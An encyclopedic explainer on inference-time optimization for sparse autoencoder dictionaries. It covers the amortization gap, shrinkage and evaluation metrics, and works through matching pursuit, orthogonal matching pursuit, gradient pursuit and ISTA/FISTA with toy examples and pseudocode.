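# Inference-time optimization with trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries

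## What does a sparse autoencoder's encoder do, and why replace it?

Inference-time optimization (ITO) is a technique for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ordinarily, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, picks the directions and their weights in a single pass. ITO keeps the list but replaces the encoder with an algorithm that solves for the weights separately on each input. Lewis Smith described the method for language-model SAEs in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of research notes from April 2024. Other groups have since also run such algorithms during training.

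### Activations, superposition and the SAE

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that SAE researchers often use, this vector has 2,304 entries. Individual entries, or neurons, are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

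The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that the model represents more features than it has dimensions, with each feature corresponding to a direction in activation space instead of to a neuron. A 2,304-dimensional space has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Their slight overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once. Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can respond to many concepts even when there are no more features than neurons, and that methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even without superposition.

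An SAE tries to undo the packing. Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ entries and $z$ for its code, a list of $m$ coefficients, with $m$ much larger than $n$. The encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $D$ are the atoms $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and together they form the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. A latent is one atom together with the coefficient it receives on each input. In the original design, training minimizes

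$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values (the L1 norm). What researchers want to keep small is L0, the number of nonzero coefficients, but that count has a zero derivative almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They also hold every atom at length one. Otherwise training could shrink all the coefficients and lengthen the atoms to match, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

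Four versions of $\sigma$ recur in this literature:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest of the sparsity to the L1 penalty.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each input, with no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the $Bk$ largest values across a training batch of $B$ inputs, so that some inputs get more latents than others, and switches to one fixed threshold after training.
- JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise outputs zero.

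All four start from the latent's pre-activation, which is the dot product of the activation and one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, plus a bias.

### Two problems in one network

Training an SAE combines two tasks that Smith's note separates. Dictionary learning uses a large number of activations to find a set of atoms that can represent each of them sparsely. Sparse inference takes the dictionary as given and looks for the best sparse code for one activation. Classical sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to model the visual cortex, alternates between the two, solving for the codes and then updating the atoms.

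Sparse inference is an optimization problem, and it comes in two forms. The first fixes the number of atoms (leaving out the bias for brevity):

$$\min_z \|x - Dz\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z\|_0 \le k.$$

The second puts a price on the coefficients:

$$\min_z \|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Usually the coefficients must also be nonnegative, as in an SAE. The fixed-L0 form is exactly the problem one wants to solve, but solving it by brute force is intractable. With 16,384 atoms and $k = 40$, there are more than $10^{120}$ sets of atoms to try, so practical methods such as matching pursuit build a set greedily. The L1 form is convex, so an iterative method such as ISTA can approach its true minimum, but $\lambda$ controls the number of atoms only indirectly.

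Whether the best code is also the true one depends on the dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) lists the standard assumptions: many more atoms than dimensions, at most $k$ of them active, and no two atoms with a cosine similarity above some small bound. The last assumption is doubtful for language models, where Barez and colleagues think strong overlap between feature directions is probably unavoidable. When atoms overlap strongly, several sparse codes can produce the same activation.

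Solving either problem from scratch for every token is slow. An encoder amortizes the work because it is trained once and then computes each new code with a single matrix multiplication. This shortcut can produce a worse code than the best one available with the same dictionary, and the difference is called the amortization gap.

### Why one pass can fall short

Suppose an SAE has learned the true dictionary perfectly, and suppose its encoder simply projects the activation onto each atom. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, write out what latent $i$ then receives:

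$$d_i^\top x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, z_j.$$

The first term is the coefficient we want. The sum is interference from every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with atom $i$. If all the atoms were perpendicular, the sum would vanish and one projection would be enough, but they cannot all be perpendicular when the dictionary has more atoms than dimensions.

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms in the plane, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$. If the activation is exactly $d_3$, latent 1 has a pre-activation of 0.8, although feature 1 is absent. If the activation is $0.8\,d_1$, latent 1 also has a pre-activation of 0.8, which is now the correct value. Since the two pre-activations are equal, no threshold can separate the two cases.

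The encoder can learn to compensate for overlap between atoms by projecting along directions other than the atoms themselves. For example, the direction $(1, -4/3)$ gives zero on $d_3$ and still gives 1 on $d_1$. But it gives $-4/3$ on $d_2$, which can turn off latent 1 when features 1 and 2 occur together. With more atoms than dimensions, an encoder row generally cannot be perpendicular to all the other atoms at once.

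The encoder has no way to discount evidence that another atom already accounts for. Statisticians call this discounting explaining away, and Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with a wet lawn. Either rain or a sprinkler could have wet the grass. If the roof is also wet, that suggests rain, and the sprinkler becomes a less likely cause even though the grass has not changed. An iterative method can do the equivalent in the plane by assigning $d_3$ a coefficient of 1 and subtracting it, which leaves nothing for $d_1$.

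*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity must have an amortization gap when there are more features than input dimensions and an input can combine two or more features, even if the true code is recoverable in principle. The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse code exactly, so such an encoder could still do well on most inputs in practice.

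Vafaii and colleagues extend the result to more of the encoders in current use. They assume that features switch on and off independently and that the activation carries Gaussian noise. If an atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom, no choice of weights, bias and output function makes its latent equal the true probability that the feature is present. This is because the direction in activation space that matters for judging the feature changes from input to input, while an encoder row stays fixed. The result covers ReLU SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs with their fixed threshold, and the weight-sharing form of gated SAEs, which separate the choice of latents from the size of their coefficients.

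The proof doesn't cover TopK, because whether one latent fires depends on the pre-activations of all the others. This competition is still cruder than explaining away, because TopK doesn't subtract one latent's contribution before computing another's pre-activation. In the example above, a TopK encoder with $k = 2$ that projects onto the atoms would represent the activation $d_3$ as $d_3 + 0.8\,d_1$, because 0.8 is the second-largest projection.

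How much this matters depends on how many features are active together. In compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a per-input method can recover a code with $k$ active features out of $m$ from roughly $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, provided the dictionary is well behaved. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) cites a bound by Garg and colleagues under which the number of dimensions must grow roughly with $k^2$ for a linear readout to be accurate for every feature on every input. With 34 active features out of 16,384, the first formula gives about 210 dimensions and the lower bound for linear readout gives about 2,000. Neither formula fixes its constant, so these figures only indicate the size of the gap. The linear bound is also a worst case, and on random inputs much of the interference cancels. Still,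 *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs performed much worse than per-input methods on synthetic data, even where theory guarantees exact recovery.

### Shrinkage

SAEs that train with an L1 penalty have another defect, unrelated to overlapping atoms. The penalty grows with the size of the coefficients, so training settles on values that are systematically too small, which researchers call shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives the simplest case, an SAE with one feature whose true coefficient is 1. The loss for a coefficient $c$ is $(1-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is lowest at $c = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the SAE outputs 1/2, where the loss is 0.75, compared with 1 at the correct coefficient. The smaller coefficient doesn't make the representation any sparser,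 since one latent is active either way.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2024) tested for shrinkage directly by keeping each SAE's decoder and choice of latents fixed and re-solving only for the sizes of the coefficients. In ReLU SAEs, the coefficients rose on average, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them. In TopK SAEs, which have no penalty, they did not systematically rise or fall. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found the same result.

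The TopK result matters more for ITO because re-solving noticeably improved the reconstruction there too, even though TopK coefficients are not biased. They are still imprecise, and this test does not measure errors in the choice of latents. Removing shrinkage therefore does not close the amortization gap. Solving the inference problem exactly does not always remove shrinkage either, since 1/2 is the exact optimum of the L1 form in the one-feature case. An algorithm that uses a fixed number of atoms and then fits their coefficients by least squares avoids the bias.

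### What ITO is for

One reason to replace the encoder is that a better algorithm should give a closer reconstruction from the same number of atoms. Google DeepMind had another reason, the main motive for Smith's study, which was to separate the quality of the dictionary from that of the encoder. When an SAE reconstructs poorly, the atoms may be bad or the encoder may be using good atoms badly, and the SAE's output doesn't show which. Running the same algorithm on two dictionaries removes the encoders from the comparison. It also gives a curve of reconstruction against sparsity for each dictionary, because the user can choose the number of atoms, whereas a trained encoder normally gives one point. For some uses, only the atoms matter. In steering, for instance, researchers add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and this step doesn't use the encoder.

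SAEs have one-pass encoders, even if iterative algorithms are better at inference, partly because one pass is faster. The other reason is a concern that Smith attributes to Anthropic's early work on SAEs. A sufficiently powerful algorithm might find "features" that reconstruct activations well but that the language model does not use, since the model itself is unlikely to run an iterative search to read its own activations. Smith thought the concern important, but considered it much less of a problem for ITO than for full sparse coding because an ordinary SAE has already learned the dictionary. Some risk remains because ITO still selects which atoms to use, and does so only to improve reconstruction, so the measures below go well beyond reconstruction error.

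### How researchers measure the result

The L0 of a whole SAE is the average number of nonzero coefficients per input. Using more atoms per input allows a closer fit, so comparing two methods means little unless they have the same L0. A method's sparsity-reconstruction frontier is the best reconstruction it reaches at each L0.

Reconstruction itself has two common measures. Variance explained is

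$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}(x)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Loss recovered looks at the language model instead. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction in the middle of the model's computation and see how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

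Here $L$ is the model's prediction loss and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. In one example from Google DeepMind's notes, an SAE for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeroing the activation raised it above 10. The loss recovered was therefore about 97.5%. Zeroing the activation increases the loss so much that scores tend to cluster near 100%, so a difference of one percentage point can be meaningful.

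Neither number measures whether the atoms are the right ones. Checking that requires data whose true features are known, and the standard source is now a synthetic benchmark. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. Some features are correlated, many are arranged in hierarchies, and their frequencies range from common to very rare. The paper recommends training SAEs with only 4,096 latents on these data, because real SAEs presumably also have fewer latents than their language model has features.

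When the true atoms are known, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine similarity between learned and true atoms, paired one to one to maximize total similarity. O'Neill and colleagues also use the name for the average correlation between true and inferred coefficients, so it matters which one a result refers to. An SAE can have an MCC of 1 without finding every feature. With 4,096 latents, 12,288 of the benchmark's features would still have no latent of their own.

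F1 against true firings scores the codes one latent at a time, treating each latent as a detector for the feature its atom matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fired, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers test with concepts that people can label instead. In sparse probing, they take a concept such as positive sentiment, find the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without it, and train a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means a single latent tracks the concept.

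In feature absorption, a latent fails to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent has taken over that part of its role. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may fire on nearly all such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. Training favors this because one active latent is sparser than two, but the general latent then misses examples unpredictably. To detect absorption, researchers look for inputs on which a linear classifier for the concept responds, the main latents for the concept do not, and another latent represents it instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

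*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines sparse probing, absorption, loss recovered and five other tests into one suite for SAEs trained on language models, and applies it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEs that reconstructed better at a given sparsity did not reliably score better on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of their latents, were slightly behind on reconstruction but well ahead at separating concepts. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, scores on the suite also vary a good deal between training runs, so a small lead from a single run is weak evidence that one method is better.

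## How do pursuit algorithms and ISTA compute a code from a fixed dictionary?

ITO borrows its algorithms from signal processing, where researchers have written signals as sparse sums of predefined waveforms since the early 1990s. Finding a sparse code with a trained SAE dictionary is the same problem. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) states that finding the best such sum is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Pursuit algorithms therefore choose the atoms one at a time, while ISTA solves the easier L1 form of the problem.

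Here, $x$ is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias, every atom has length one, and $r = x - Dz$ is the residual. The three atoms from the earlier example, $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$, are enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose features 1 and 2 are both present with coefficient 1, so $x = d_1 + d_2 = (1,1)$.

### Matching pursuit

Mallat and Zhang (1993), in *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries*, introduced the simplest pursuit algorithm, which some researchers now also use as an SAE's encoder during training. It takes the inner product of every atom with the residual, picks the atom with the largest one, adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution from the residual:

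```
matching_pursuit(x, D, k):
    z = zeros(number of atoms)
    r = x
    repeat k times:
        g = D.T @ r                # one inner product per atom
        i = argmax(abs(g))
        z[i] = z[i] + g[i]         # add, do not overwrite
        r = r - g[i] * D[:, i]
    return z
```

After the subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just used. By Pythagoras, the squared error therefore falls by exactly $g_i^2$:

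$$\|r_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - g_i^2.$$

The atom with the largest inner product is thus the one that reduces the error most on its own. The rule does not account for how well that atom will combine with later ones.

For $x = (1,1)$, the inner products with $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 1, 1 and 1.4. Matching pursuit picks $d_3$, which is not one of the two features present, and gives it a coefficient of 1.4. This leaves a residual of $(-0.12, 0.16)$, whose inner products with the atoms are $-0.12$, 0.16 and 0. The second step adds $d_2$ with a coefficient of 0.16 and leaves a residual of $(-0.12, 0)$, for a squared error of 0.0144. A third step would make the reconstruction exact by giving $d_1$ a coefficient of $-0.12$. The code would then use three atoms instead of two, with a negative coefficient on a feature that is present.

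SAE codes normally have no negative coefficients, so the algorithm is usually changed to pick the atom with the largest inner product with the residual, without taking absolute values, and to stop when no inner product is positive. In the example, it then stops after two steps because none of the three atoms has a positive inner product with the residual $(-0.12, 0)$, even though a nonnegative code with zero error exists.

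The coefficient 1.4 was right for $d_3$ only while $d_3$ was the only atom in the code. Once $d_2$ joins the code, the coefficient of $d_3$ should shrink, but matching pursuit can change an old coefficient only by picking the same atom again. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, illustrate this problem with two vectors in a plane. With only $d_2$ and $d_3$ in the dictionary and signs unrestricted, matching pursuit alternates between them, adding 1.4 to $d_3$, 0.16 to $d_2$, $-0.096$ to $d_3$, 0.0576 to $d_2$, and so on. Each step after the first multiplies the squared error by 0.36, the square of the overlap between the two atoms. The error approaches zero but never reaches it, even though the two atoms are enough for an exact fit.

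### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Pati and colleagues' remedy, orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), selects atoms by the same rule but then refits the coefficients of all the atoms selected so far. If $S$ is the set of selected atoms and $D_S$ contains only those columns of the dictionary, the new coefficients are the least-squares solution

$$z_S = (D_S^\top D_S)^{-1} D_S^\top x.$$

In the pseudocode, this replaces the last two lines of the loop:

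```
        S = S + {i}
        z[S] = least_squares(D[:, S], x)
        r = x - D @ z
```

OMP can avoid solving the whole system again at each step by splitting the new atom into a part that the old atoms can produce and a remainder $\gamma$ that they cannot. The new atom's coefficient is its inner product with the residual divided by $\|\gamma\|^2$, and the old coefficients go down to compensate for the shared part. In the example, $d_2 = 0.6\,d_3 + \gamma$ with $\|\gamma\|^2 = 0.64$. The coefficient of $d_2$ is therefore $0.16/0.64 = 0.25$ instead of 0.16, and that of $d_3$ drops from 1.4 to $1.4 - 0.6 \times 0.25 = 1.25$. The reconstruction $1.25\,d_3 + 0.25\,d_2$ equals $(1,1)$ exactly.

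The residual is now perpendicular to every selected atom, so OMP never picks the same atom twice. With a finite dictionary, it reaches the closest possible reconstruction in no more steps than there are atoms. On a test signal that Pati and colleagues built from three atoms of a 351-atom dictionary, OMP finished in three steps, while matching pursuit needed about twenty times as much computation. On another signal, OMP again took fewer steps, but each step required more computation, and OMP needed three to eight times as much computation as matching pursuit to reach a given error.

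OMP finds the best reconstruction from the atoms it has selected, but it may not select the best atoms. Refitting can push the coefficient of a bad early choice towards zero, although the atom still takes up one of the $k$ places.

### Gradient pursuit

Thomas Blumensath and Mike Davies designed gradient pursuit, the method Google DeepMind chose for ITO, to be nearly as accurate as OMP without the exact refit. It selects each atom as OMP does, then updates the coefficients of all the selected atoms with a single gradient descent step.

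The gradient costs almost nothing extra. With respect to the selected coefficients, the gradient of the squared error $\|x - D_S z_S\|^2$ is $-2D_S^\top r$. The direction of steepest descent is therefore

$$g = D_S^\top r,$$

which is the list of inner products that the algorithm has just computed to select an atom, cut down to the atoms in $S$. It remains to decide how far to go. Moving the coefficients by $\alpha g$ changes the reconstruction by $\alpha c$, where $c = D_S\, g$, and the squared error becomes

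$$\|r - \alpha c\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2\alpha\, r^\top c + \alpha^2 \|c\|^2.$$

This is a parabola in $\alpha$. Setting its derivative, $-2\,r^\top c + 2\alpha\|c\|^2$, to zero gives the best step size:

$$\alpha = \frac{r^\top c}{\|c\|^2} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|D_S\, g\|^2}.$$

The second form follows because $r^\top D_S\, g = g^\top g$. If the selected atoms are mutually perpendicular, $\|D_S\,g\|$ equals $\|g\|$, so the step size is 1 and a single step reaches exactly the least-squares solution that OMP would compute. The more the atoms overlap, the further the result of a single step can be from that solution.

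Blumensath and Davies (2009) show in *Stagewise Weak Gradient Pursuits* that one gradient step multiplies the error in excess of the least-squares error by at most $\big((\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)\big)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $D_S^\top D_S$. For two atoms, this factor is the square of their overlap. They also cite their earlier proof that the squared residual shrinks at every step by at least a fixed factor that depends only on the dictionary.

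The first two steps of gradient pursuit always match those of matching pursuit, because after the first step the residual is perpendicular to the first atom, so the gradient for that atom's coefficient is zero. On $x = (1,1)$, both methods therefore reach coefficients of 1.4 and 0.16. They can differ from the third step on. Nonnegative matching pursuit cannot improve on this code, but a third gradient step lowers the coefficient of $d_3$ to 1.304 and the squared error from 0.0144 to 0.0052. This step multiplies the error by 0.36, the largest factor the bound allows for an overlap of 0.6.

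Random dictionaries are easier than this example. *In Greedy Pursuit of New Directions* (Blumensath and Davies) tested gradient pursuit on 1,000 random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, with a signal built from 64 random atoms of each. Gradient pursuit reconstructed the signals better than matching pursuit, and it came close to OMP over a wide range of sparsity levels. Reconstruction was better still with a variant that makes each step's direction conjugate to the previous one, so that the new step does not undo the last one's progress. Taking several gradient steps after each selection can also bring the result closer to OMP.

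#### Why Google DeepMind chose it

Fast versions of OMP solve the least-squares problem exactly by factorizing a matrix and updating the factors each time they add an atom. These operations are sequential, and their memory access patterns suit a CPU but not the GPUs and TPUs that run language models. Google DeepMind wanted to insert the reconstruction into the middle of a model's forward pass without moving activations to the CPU and back. Gradient pursuit consists almost entirely of multiplications by the dictionary, which GPUs and TPUs do well. Smith's implementation stores the code as a full vector of mostly zeros because dense multiplication is usually faster on this hardware than keeping track of the nonzero entries.

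OMP also has trouble with SAE codes because their coefficients must be nonnegative, and standard least squares can return negative ones. Fixing this requires a different solver at every step. Gradient pursuit only needs to drop the absolute value from its selection rule and set any negative coefficients to zero after each step.

The second change has a side effect. The formula for $\alpha$ gives the best step before clipping, and clipping can make the result worse than taking no step. Take $x = (1.14, -0.27)$ and suppose the current code is 1 on $d_1$ and 0.05 on $d_3$, perhaps because the run started from an encoder's output instead of zero. The squared error is 0.1. The inner products with $d_1$ and $d_3$ are 0.1 and $-0.1$, and the formula gives $\alpha = 5$. The full step would fit $x$ exactly with coefficients of 1.5 and $-0.45$. Clipping removes the $-0.45$ but keeps the 1.5, which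 fits $x$ only in combination with the $-0.45$, and the error roughly doubles to 0.2025. With half the step, the clipped code has an error of 0.085. An implementation should therefore check the error after clipping and shorten the step if the error has increased.

The pseudocode in Google DeepMind's post also needs correcting before anyone runs it. Its matching pursuit uses the absolute value of the inner product as the coefficient, which loses the sign, and overwrites the old coefficient when the same atom comes up again. Its gradient pursuit computes the reconstruction with an elementwise product where it needs a matrix product, and the outer function returns nothing. A corrected nonnegative version, with the check on the step size added, is:

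```
gradient_pursuit(x, D, k):
    z = zeros(number of atoms)
    repeat k times:
        r = x - D @ z
        p = D.T @ r                      # inner products with the residual
        S = (z > 0)                      # atoms in use
        i = argmax(p)
        if p[i] > 0:
            S[i] = True                  # bring in the best atom
        g = where(S, p, 0)               # gradient on the atoms in use
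        if all(g == 0):
            break
        c = D @ g
        step = (r @ c) / (c @ c)
        z_new = maximum(z + step * g, 0)
        while norm(x - D @ z_new) > norm(r):
            step = step / 2
            z_new = maximum(z + step * g, 0)
        z = z_new
    return z
```

After $k$ rounds the code has at most $k$ atoms. It can have fewer, because the best atom in a round may already be in use. Smith found this rarely happens in practice. Blumensath and Davies advise allowing repeated selection, on theoretical and experimental grounds, because a single gradient step leaves the residual only roughly perpendicular to the atoms in use. In the nonnegative version, clipping can also remove an atom, which gives that version a limited ability to undo earlier choices. The basic pursuit algorithms lack this ability.

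Every method so far needs at least as many rounds as the code has atoms. The method in Blumensath and Davies's 2009 paper can use fewer because each round adds every atom whose inner product is at least a set fraction of the largest. With that fraction set to 0.7 and an exact refit, its accuracy on random dictionaries was close to OMP's, and it took fewer rounds.

### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) minimizes the L1 objective, $\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, over nonnegative codes. Several groups developed it independently. In *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004) proved that it converges. If the atoms were perpendicular, each coefficient could be computed separately by taking the inner product of its atom with $x$, subtracting $\lambda/2$, and replacing a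 negative result with zero. When atoms overlap, the best value of one coefficient depends on the others. Daubechies and colleagues add a term to the objective that cancels this dependence and is zero at the current code. They minimize this easier objective exactly, move to its solution, and repeat.

With $\eta$ as the step size, one iteration is

$$z \leftarrow \max\!\Big(0,\; z + \eta D^\top (x - Dz) - \tfrac{\eta\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

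The algorithm thus takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error, subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient, and clips at zero. Without the nonnegativity constraint, it would instead pull every coefficient towards zero from either side. The pseudocode is very short:

```
ista(x, D, lam, steps):
    eta = 1 / largest_eigenvalue(D.T @ D)
    z = zeros(number of atoms)
    repeat steps times:
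        z = maximum(z + eta * D.T @ (x - D @ z) - eta * lam / 2, 0)
    return z
```

If the code starts at zero, the first ISTA iteration gives $\max(0,\ \eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda/2)$. This is a ReLU encoder whose rows are scaled copies of the atoms and whose biases are all $-\eta\lambda/2$. The encoder omits the later iterations, which recompute the residual and adjust each atom's coefficient to account for what the other atoms already reconstruct. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* describes LISTA, a hybrid of the encoder and ISTA that turns a fixed number of ISTA iterations into network layers and trains their weights.

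The step size must be small enough for the iteration to converge, and $1/\lambda_{\max}(D^\top D)$ is a safe choice. This value shrinks as the dictionary grows. For 16,384 unit-length atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the eigenvalues of $DD^\top$ average about 7.1, so the largest is at least 7.1 and the step size is at most 0.14. ISTA converges slowly even on the toy dictionary, where the largest eigenvalue is 2 and the step size is 1/2. With $x = d_3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the first iteration gives $(0.35, 0.25, 0.45)$, so all three atoms are active. Their coefficients then change by about 0.01 or less per iteration, and those of $d_1$ and $d_2$ take more than forty iterations to reach zero.

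Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, speed this up by adding momentum. Their version, FISTA, applies the same update, but to a point $y$ that it gets by continuing in the direction of the last move:

$$y_{k+1} = z_k + \frac{\tau_k - 1}{\tau_{k+1}}\,(z_k - z_{k-1}), \qquad \tau_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4\tau_k^2}}{2}, \qquad \tau_1 = 1.$$

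An iteration costs practically the same as before. Write $F$ for the objective, $z^*$ for a minimizer and $L = 2\lambda_{\max}(D^\top D)$. Beck and Teboulle prove that after $k$ iterations

$$F(z_k) - F(z^*) \le \frac{L\|z_0 - z^*\|^2}{2k} \ \text{ for ISTA}, \qquad F(z_k) - F(z^*) \le \frac{2L\|z_0 - z^*\|^2}{(k+1)^2} \ \text{ for FISTA}.$$

At 100 iterations, FISTA's convergence bound is about 25 times tighter than ISTA's. In one image-deblurring test, FISTA needed 275 iterations to match what ISTA achieved after 10,000.

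Because the L1 problem is convex, ISTA eventually reaches the minimum of the L1 objective from any starting point. No pursuit algorithm guarantees this, since a bad early choice of atom can leave it stuck. But the objective includes the L1 penalty, so ISTA shrinks coefficients just as L1 training does. When a single atom explains an activation, its coefficient is too small by $\lambda/2$, or by $\lambda$ in papers that put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error. Hitting a target L0 also takes trial and error, because the number of active atoms at a given $\lambda$ varies from one activation to the next.

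### An exact reconstruction from the wrong atoms

The table shows the code $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ that each method computes for each of two activations. The encoders are tied, meaning their rows are the atoms. ISTA runs until it converges, with $\lambda = 0.2$.

| Method | Code for $x = d_3$ | Squared error | Code for $x = d_1 + d_2$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True code | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
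| ReLU encoder, no bias | (0.8, 0.6, 1) | 1 | (1, 1, 1.4) | 1.96 |
| ReLU encoder, bias −0.8 | (0, 0, 0.2) | 0.64 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.296 |
| Matching or gradient pursuit, at most 2 steps | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0.16, 1.4) | 0.0144 |
| OMP, at most 2 steps | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0.25, 1.25) | 0 |
| ISTA | (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.01 | (0, 0.1875, 1.1875) | 0.0125 |

For $x = d_3$, the pursuit algorithms find $d_3$ in one step, and ISTA finds the same atom but shrinks its coefficient by the expected 0.1. Without a bias, the encoder activates all three latents and reconstructs the activation at twice its size. A bias of $-0.8$ is just enough to turn off the two false latents, but it also lowers the correct one by 0.8.

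For $x = d_1 + d_2$, the iterative methods all reconstruct $x$ far better than either encoder, but they are wrong about which features are present. They leave out feature 1 and give the largest coefficient to feature 3, which is absent. OMP's code has zero error and an L0 of 2, so it would look perfect on the usual measures.

ISTA ends up with the same wrong pair even without a greedy first choice of $d_3$, because that pair scores better on ISTA's objective. Its coefficients add up to 1.5, against 2 for the true code, since $d_3$ points roughly in the direction of the sum and covers most of it with a single coefficient. An exact L0 solver would not reliably find the true code either, because both codes use two atoms and have zero error.

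A better solver gets closer to the minimum of its objective, but the objective includes only reconstruction error and sparsity, not whether the atoms correspond to the features that produced the activation. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, makes the same point about dictionary learning, where the optimization sets the atoms as well as the codes. Dorrell proves that in a perfect solution of the nonnegative L1 problem, no latent is active only when some other latent is. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and another for ASCII characters in base64. It has to split the general concept, even if the language model represents it as a unit.

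How often a solver picks the wrong atoms depends on the data as well as the dictionary. The two true coefficients in the example are equal, which is a bad case for greedy methods because an atom between the two features can easily have a larger inner product with the input than either feature does. In Blumensath and Davies's simulations with random dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, OMP recovered the correct atoms less often when every active coefficient was 1 or $-1$ than when the coefficients came from a normal distribution. L1 methods are known to be insensitive to this difference. With normally distributed coefficients, OMP did better than the L1 method when it was allowed to select twice as many atoms as the signal contained and only the largest coefficients were then kept. This helped because atoms wrongly chosen early tended to end up with small coefficients.

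### When is a sparse code unique?

In the example, no method could have identified the true code from the activation alone, because a second code fits equally well and is just as sparse. In a plane, any two nonparallel atoms can produce any activation if negative coefficients are allowed, so a two-atom code is never unique once the dictionary has a third atom. Requiring nonnegative coefficients can rule out some of the alternatives. Here it rules out $d_1$ with $d_3$, which would need a coefficient of $-1/3$ on $d_1$, but it leaves $d_2$ with $d_3$.

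With more dimensions, sparse codes can be unique. Suppose two different codes with at most $k$ atoms each give the same activation. Their difference is then a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that sums to zero. So if no combination of $2k$ or fewer atoms with nonzero coefficients sums to zero, each code with at most $k$ atoms is the only such code for its activation. This condition holds when few atoms are active and the atoms do not overlap much. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives this condition and a stronger one, restricted isometry, under which every combination of up to $2k$ atoms has roughly the same length as its coefficient vector. Sparse codes that are far apart then give activations that are far apart, and according to the paper, ISTA and FISTA converge to the right code.

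Random dictionaries meet the weaker condition. Blumensath and Davies note that if the atoms point in random directions and there is no noise, a code is almost certainly unique when it has fewer active atoms than half the number of dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, that would allow more than a thousand active atoms, far above the L0 of any SAE in normal use.

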